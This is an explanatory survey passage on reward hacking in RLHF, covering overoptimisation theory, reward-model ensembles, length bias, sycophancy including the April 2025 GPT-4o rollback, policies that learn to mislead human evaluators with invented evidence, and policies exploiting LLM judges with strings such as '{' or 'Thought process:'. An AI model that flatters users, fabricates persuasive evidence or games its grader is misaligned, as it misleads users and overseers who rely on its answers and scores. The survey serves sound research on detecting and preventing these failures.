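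They found no clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that has moved $K$ nats from its starting point and learned from $M$ comparisons can then gain at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

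where $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt, a stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The part with $K$ explains why the square root of the KL divergence is the natural scale. At 5.91 nats the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and even a perfect grader that picks the best of 1,000 answers gains only 3.24 on average.

The part with $M$ is less encouraging. Doubling the number of labels justifies only about 0.7 nats of further optimisation.

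Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ fit nearly as well (0.990), while growth proportional to $M$ fit poorly (0.571). These results support slow growth but barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. The slow growth persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

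Their theory covers the height of the peak but not the descent after it. The proofs use an ideal proxy that always equals the expected gold score given the labels, which can't be hacked on average. In their experiments, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they left training policies and using human preferences to future work.

### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score. The penalty worked like early stopping. It can keep a policy from moving past the point where the gold score peaks, but a developer still has to know where that point is. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

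Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the KL penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus error. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no more true quality than the initial model.

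Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Outputs with an error above 10,000 then have a probability of 1 in 100 million. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise behaves like the initial model, gains at least about 10 in average proxy reward. The cost is about 0.01 nats. If it goes after errors above a million, once in 100,000 answers, the gain is the same and the cost drops to about 0.00015 nats. Under a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, producing errors above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers would cost about 10 nats. (The $\chi^2$ measure from *Correlated Proxies* doesn't have this weakness here, since it comes to about 100 in both of the heavy-tailed cases.)

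Real reward models seem to fall in the safe, light-tailed category. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous case. In a small adversarial audit, they also used an optimiser to search for high-scoring strings. The best string it found scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but the initial model was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1 percent of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence from that model.

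The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would probably not lead to them. Capping the reward rules them out. Light tails alone aren't enough for safety, because the paper's positive result, that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, also requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. Gao and colleagues' falling curves also suggest that it fails, because independent light-tailed errors shouldn't produce them.

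### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons but from different random starting weights may agree on familiar outputs and disagree on strange ones. Suppose three models score an honest answer at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and a reward-hacking answer at 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1. Averaging the scores favors the reward-hacking answer, 1.1 to 1.0, but using the lowest score favors the honest answer, 0.9 to 0.1.

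Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with up to 12,500 samples for best-of-n. They optimized against the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or its average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. With best-of-n, the gold score did not visibly decline under either of the last two rules, but it did decline under the plain average when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the last two rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

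Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an alternative that needs less, a single network with three output layers. In long PPO runs scored by a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters, policies trained with this network did about as well as policies trained with three separate networks.

An ensemble does not protect against an error that all its members share. If all three models had scored the trick at 2.0, neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement would have reduced its reward. Members trained on the same data are likely to share errors, for example if the labellers consistently favoured a certain tone. Eisenstein and colleagues state this limitation in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (2023): "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

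More recent evidence for penalising uncertainty is weak. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) estimated a reward model's uncertainty by scoring each answer four times with random parts of the network switched off, then subtracted the spread from the reward. Abahana compared answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints and counted how often the proxy score rose while a language-model judge's score fell. This happened in 14.5 percent of cases under aggressive PPO, 11.3 percent with a weak penalty and 10.9 percent with a stronger one. The confidence intervals for both reductions include zero, and the policies were only about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

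### Reward models that discard information

Another approach is to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant cues. *InfoRM* (2024) does this with an information bottleneck. The network compresses each answer into a short internal code and computes the reward from that code alone. Training favours codes that help predict which answer people prefer, and a second term in the training objective, with an adjustable weight, penalises any other information they carry. The code should therefore omit any habit of phrasing that doesn't help predict preferences, so the policy can't earn reward for it later.

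In simulated training with a gold model, the bottleneck improved results more than enlarging the reward model did. It was also more stable than a standard reward model with a KL penalty, across a range of penalty strengths, when a quarter of the labels were wrong and the proxy had 1.4 billion parameters. But the bottleneck can only remove cues that don't help predict the labels. If labellers tend to prefer longer or more flattering answers, length and flattery do help, so training encourages the bottleneck to keep them.

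A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), found that the code can also help flag suspicious outputs during training. Hacked answers lay much further from the initial model's answers than normal ones did, measured by a distance that accounts for how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. But GPT-4 judged which answers were hacked, so the result shows only that the distance matches GPT-4's judgements, not whether it also detects hacks that GPT-4 would miss.

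## Chat answers that please or persuade without being right

People tend to prefer chat answers that are longer, agree with them or argue well, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preferences. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when a single score has to represent many human criteria. A policy can usually add these traits more easily than it can improve its answers.

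### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by their upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in each pair and was prompted to make one of them worse. Training made answers longer on all three, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

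Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so about 2 percent of the gain was unrelated to length. The figure was 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

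Some extra length is useful. If an answer gets longer because it adds a missing step, it moves to a longer bucket, and this method attributes all of its improvement to length. The 2 percent may therefore understate the real improvement.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

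The target length $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, so an answer of 156 tokens earned a reward of 1 and one of 78 tokens earned 0.5. The KL penalty stayed in place. The table shows how often simulated annotators (language models prompted to choose between two answers) preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
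| PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward on all three. The simulated annotators' own length bias can't fully explain this. On RLCD, the longest of 8 answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52 percent of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 98 tokens and won 64 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy added more descriptive text instead. Without the penalty, its win rate on RLCD fell to 51 percent.

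So training for length probably did improve some answers. But the reward models added almost nothing beyond what a word count could supply. On WebGPT, the learned reward produced answers about twice as long as the length formula did (230 tokens against 118), but their win rate was only 2 points higher.

The bias toward longer answers was much milder in the data than in the trained reward model's scores. WebGPT's labellers chose the longer answer 55.7 percent of the time, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same question correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

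Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones worked well on Stack. The policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57 percent of the time. But on WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly changed the correlation with length.

### Agreeable answers

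Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

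To test whether people prefer responses that agree with the user, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a model to predict the human choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

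Optimisation can turn a shift of that size into a strong habit. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose agreeing answers score $\delta$ higher than otherwise similar answers that disagree. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A 56 percent chance of winning a comparison corresponds to $\delta = 0.24$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of 11, and a model that agreed with false claims 10 percent of the time ends up agreeing 55 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value Singhal and colleagues used, it ends up at 98 percent. (Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, and a reward for truthfulness pulls the other way.)

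*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more sycophantic. As *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the result, the effect depends on whether the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view already tend to get high reward. That condition doesn't always hold. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. Some forms of sycophancy did rise during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was also present before it began, so preference training can't be its only source.

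In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model, which had learned from both human and AI judgements, to score replies to users who stated one of 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Some of this preference was presumably for a fuller, more polished answer, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 by another preference model's score, while the corrections gave no details. When the truthful answer explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

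Crowd-workers also tended to prefer answers that explained the truth over answers that agreed with a misconception, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement.

Sharma and colleagues then had a model prompted to be sycophantic write 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model selected a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time. A selector that always preferred truthful answers would have done so about 25 percent of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available. Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation made the same preference model select fewer sycophantic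 ones, so it could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Crowd-workers had trouble with the harder misconceptions, so preference training might make a policy's errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with answer keys. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems.

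The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with a person's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

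Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the outputs. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
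|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from differences in which questions they missed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the increase either.

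On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In one case it cited made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator gave them as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

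When Wen and colleagues trained on the answer key instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards had caused the problem.

The rewards on the reading task, however, were worse than the paper suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify one, training could reward little besides plausible arguments.

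Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version, but gave both models the full passages and used a newer policy, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they withheld the full passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't return. The missing passages therefore explain the failure to learn, but the original drop in accuracy must also have depended on something else in the setup.

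*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that truncation is common in training software, and that withholding the passage simulates people who have no time to check long sources. The second argument is partly convincing for long documents, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference training produced the effect, since a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would fix them.

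The human study's results still indicate, more narrowly, that a policy rewarded for plausible arguments became better at convincing people who could check them. Its evaluators had the passage, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study. The programming result is better supported, although the code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming effect.

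Misleading answers are a more serious problem than long ones because they are harder for people to detect. A developer can count words and see that answers have doubled in length, but if a policy has learned to write errors that people accept, the people who would report the problem report an improvement instead. Their next batch of labels also gets worse. The students in the study accepted about 30 of 100 wrong programs before the policy's training and 48 after it, so a reward model trained on their new verdicts would learn from more mistakes. Wen and colleagues point out that developers' own spot checks have the same weakness. An answer key, or an evaluator with much more time, can still reveal the problem because it doesn't miss the same errors.

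### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery is more likely to sway users who rate their own conversations than to sway paid evaluators, who judge answers addressed to other people. In April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, whose training used such user ratings. Users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea uncritically, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans.

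OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

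OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good before launch, and the small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

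The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test. In the terms of the earlier experiments, the test was meant to be a gold reward but had the same error as the proxy. Aggregate scores can also hide failures on particular prompts. In 3 of 12 training settings, Abahana found reward hacking on individual prompts that didn't show in the averages.

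The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback, and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The two accounts contain no results showing how well these commitments worked.

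### Newer models and wanted agreement

Later studies still find sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 percent of the time and sided with either party to a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they heard.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy by testing 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to the released versions. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with later training did so to some extent. That training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so preference training may not be the only cause.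 The study also doesn't show how often the newest commercial assistants give in.

A model is sometimes right to give in to a user's objection, since users do catch real mistakes, but it should give up a guess more readily than an answer it has good reason to hold. Yao and colleagues therefore measured how firmly a model held its answer separately from how far a user's claim moved it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which is hard to defend as reasonable deference.

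Other studies define sycophancy differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* counts only agreement with a false claim, which excludes deserved agreement but requires a fact to check. Some of the GPT-4o update's worst behaviour, such as encouraging anger or impulsive decisions, needn't involve a false claim. Sharma and colleagues' feedback test doesn't need an answer key. They kept the essay or poem the same and changed only what the user claimed to feel about it, so if the assessment changed, the user's claim must have influenced it. The test doesn't show how much warmth people want from an assistant, however. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that current research doesn't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

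## Maths answers graded by a language model

Maths problems usually come with a reference answer, so a program can check a model's final answer against it. A program that does this with hand-written rules is called a rule-based verifier. The simplest ones compare the two answers character by character, and better ones parse mathematical notation, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same number.

The rules miss correct answers in forms that their programmers didn't expect. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the rules rejected a model's answer of 45° when the reference answer for the angle was π/4. In another, the reference was the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the rules rejected the same quantity written out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

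Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four maths datasets, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. On a sample of 1,000 answers, those labels agreed closely with two human annotators. More than 99 percent of the answers that the rules accepted were correct. The paper's headline figure is that the rules also rejected about 14 percent of correct answers, but this matches only the simplest verifier, and the other two rejected 7 or 8 percent on average. On science questions, where answers are more varied, the three rejected between 42 and 65 percent of correct answers. The rules also rejected a larger share of correct answers when a stronger model wrote them, because they tended to misjudge the complex problems that only strong models solve.

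A language model can work out that 45° equals π/4 without a specific rule. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which rules grade every answer first and a language model rechecks the answers the rules reject. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 41.0 percent before training, 55.0 percent after training with the rules alone and 57.3 percent after training with the hybrid. The hybrid added about a quarter to the training time. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the hybrid also did better than the rules on a second maths dataset and on science questions.

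### A more accurate verifier and a worse policy

The language model in the best hybrid was a small general-purpose reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. To improve it, Huang and colleagues had it grade thousands of answers, then fine-tuned it on the roughly 20,000 gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, this raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68 to 73 percent.

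When the researchers trained a policy against the fine-tuned verifier, the run looked normal for about 450 iterations, and then the training reward rose sharply. To check this reward, they had GPT-4o regrade the answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. This second score, which they call the oracle reward, fell steeply while the training reward rose, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The best checkpoint reached only 55.6 percent, hardly better than with the rules alone. On the second maths dataset, the best checkpoint scored 55.5 percent, against 58.7 percent with the rules. On science questions, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, by roughly 0.2, and the final policy scored 35.9 percent on a graduate-level test, compared with 36.4 percent for the untrained model.

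The policy's two main tricks were the familiar "{" and long strings of random characters. In its written reasoning on a sum whose correct answer is 0.3, the verifier treated the lone bracket as the set {0.3}, equated that one-element set with 0.3, and accepted the answer. The policy had never written 0.3, so the verifier must have taken the number from the reference answer. For one random string, the verifier repeated the string and labelled it equivalent to the reference.

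The rules in the hybrid gave no protection. They can accept an answer, but any answer they reject goes to the language model, which can still accept it.

GPT-4o is also a language-model judge, so the oracle reward isn't a perfect gold reward. If GPT-4o sometimes accepted the policy's tricks, the true gap was larger than the one Huang and colleagues measured. The fall in benchmark accuracy also suggests a larger gap.

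### What judges accept

Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges on 471 problems, using 13 kinds of worthless answer, including punctuation, gibberish, claims of authority and instructions to the grader. Fine-tuning had made their verifier more accurate on real attempts, but it had also raised the average share of worthless answers it accepted from 12.3 to 18.8 percent. Larger judges generally did better, but not reliably. A general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2 percent of the worthless answers, while a maths-specialised version of the same size accepted 12.0 percent.

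The most robust judges were two versions of xVerify, a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. They accepted 0.1 and 0.4 percent. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against the larger one, again as part of a hybrid, and the training reward never exceeded the oracle reward by more than 0.004. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, the policy reached 21.7 percent, slightly above the 20.4 percent from the best earlier hybrid.

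They suggest two reasons why the discriminative verifiers were robust. These verifiers don't write out any reasoning for an answer to steer, and training only on right-or-wrong verdicts may teach a model to ignore style. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and both verifiers came from the same project, so something else in their training could be responsible. But xVerify is a fine-tuned model, so its robustness does show that fine-tuning needn't make a verifier fragile.

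Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". They then tested ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, on five datasets of maths and general questions. The table shows how often several judges accepted them.

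| Judge | Average over strings and datasets | Worst string on its worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, fine-tuned for grading | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The worst case matters more than the average because a policy can exploit the grader with just one string that the grader accepts. General-Verifier rejected most of the strings nearly every time, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87 percent of the AIME problems.

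The figure for Qwen2.5-72B is hard to reconcile with the 1.2 percent that Huang and colleagues found for the same model. The two studies used mostly different strings, but both included bare punctuation, so the prompt is a likelier explanation. Huang and colleagues left the question out and told this judge to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the judge's average acceptance rate fell from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on one maths dataset and from 87.6 to zero on another. The acceptance rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a developer who changes the prompt has to measure it again. Removing the question helped less on open-domain questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, and grading essays against a rubric usually requires the question.

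Having the judge reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five votes did not reliably lower the average rate. The rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for the 72-billion-parameter judge but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with training data. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, which usually announce a plan and contain no answer, and labelled them all as wrong. After fine-tuning on these and 160,000 ordinary examples, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten strings 0.1 percent of the time and still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. None of the ten strings appeared in the added examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned strings. However, the test covers only ten fixed strings, whereas a policy in training keeps producing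 new ones. Zhao and colleagues found more by searching for phrases similar to the known ones, including "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted on 16.1 percent of the problems in one dataset.

### Which flaw a policy finds

Acceptance rates don't explain one of Huang and colleagues' results. The verifier also failed their tests before fine-tuning, yet the policy trained against that version never exploited it. They suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give an explanation that a developer can check before training.

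Reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, produces a pattern with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $f$, the expected number of rewarded responses per step is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f.$$

Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step. If a pattern appears in 4 percent of responses and the judge accepts it 63 percent of the time, it is rewarded about 256 × 0.04 × 0.63 = 6.5 times per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3 percent of responses but is accepted 90 percent of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The second pattern would stand out in a test of the judge alone, but the policy has about nine times as many chances to learn the first.

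The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such patterns unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 kinds under study, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares among the patterns across three versions of the policy. This changed how often the policy wrote a given string while the judge's acceptance rate for it stayed the same.

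The 36 main runs used seven judges. Of these runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two sets of problems (hard and easy) and the three versions of the policy. Nine more tested whether the results held for three other judges, and three used a policy with nothing planted. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, all with planted patterns and hard problems.

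In all 12 runs, the first pattern that the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 runs and was the most common at the start in only 2. The 12 runs began from three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Acceptance rate alone also separated exploited patterns from the rest well, with an AUROC of 0.937 on the 24 runs, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Most patterns fail because the judge rejects them, and how often the policy writes a pattern matters most among those that the judge accepts.

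Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The onset step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, which gives onsets at about steps 40 and 410 for the two example patterns. The runs ended at step 300, before the second onset would have occurred.

The judges included both versions of Huang and colleagues' verifier. The fine-tuned version accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems and the original on 13 percent. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers, but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in one. This helps explain the earlier difference, since the original rewarded the same behaviour less often.

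A newer judge wasn't necessarily safer. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted the string "{" on 84.7 percent of problems and almost never accepted any other string. Qwen3.8-27B, also released in 2026, accepted no string on more than 1.5 percent of problems.

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, while the acceptance rate did so in none. Two of the runs blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original runs. The policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original, so a developer who blocks one known string gains very little time.

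In the main runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find in real data. Six more runs were closer to realistic contamination, with only two patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. (Lyu and colleagues cite work in which 1 percent was enough for a hack to return during reinforcement learning.) The patterns were chosen so that exposure conflicted either with the acceptance rate or with how common the patterns were. In two of these runs, for instance, "{" was about four times as common as "Thought process:" but had a lower acceptance rate, 69 percent against 86. Exposure predicted the result correctly in all six runs.

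However, it predicts only the first pattern. The losing pattern had the higher acceptance rate in four runs, and it later took over in three of them.

The study covers one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and 14 patterns that researchers already knew about. A larger policy might find tricks whose acceptance rates nobody has measured. Planting patterns also doesn't show how they first appear, and in Huang and colleagues' runs "{" appeared without any planting. Their policy wrote 8,192 responses per iteration, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues' did, so even very rare outputs had many chances to be rewarded over 450 iterations. Nobody measured how often the policy wrote "{" at the start of training, so it is unknown whether exposure would have predicted that case.

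### Why hard problems invite exploitation

Lyu and colleagues ran each of 12 judge-policy pairs on both hard and easy problems. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed exploitation only on the easy ones. Some patterns had an exposure of up to 9.4 on easy problems and still didn't spread, largely because of GRPO's scoring.

Suppose the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the 8 answers in a group. Accepted answers have reward 1 and rejected ones 0, so the average reward is $q$. The squared distances from the average add up to

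$$8q(1-q)^2 + 8(1-q)q^2 = 8q(1-q).$$

Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives the standard deviation. GRPO's score for an accepted answer, called its advantage, is its distance above the average in units of that standard deviation:

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An answer that is the only one accepted in its group has an advantage of 2.47. With two accepted answers the figure is 1.62, and with six it is 0.54. (Some implementations divide by 8 instead of 7, which makes all of these about 7 percent larger and gives the 2.6 and 1.7 quoted earlier for one and two accepted answers.)

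The hard problems were those the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones were those it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of responses to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

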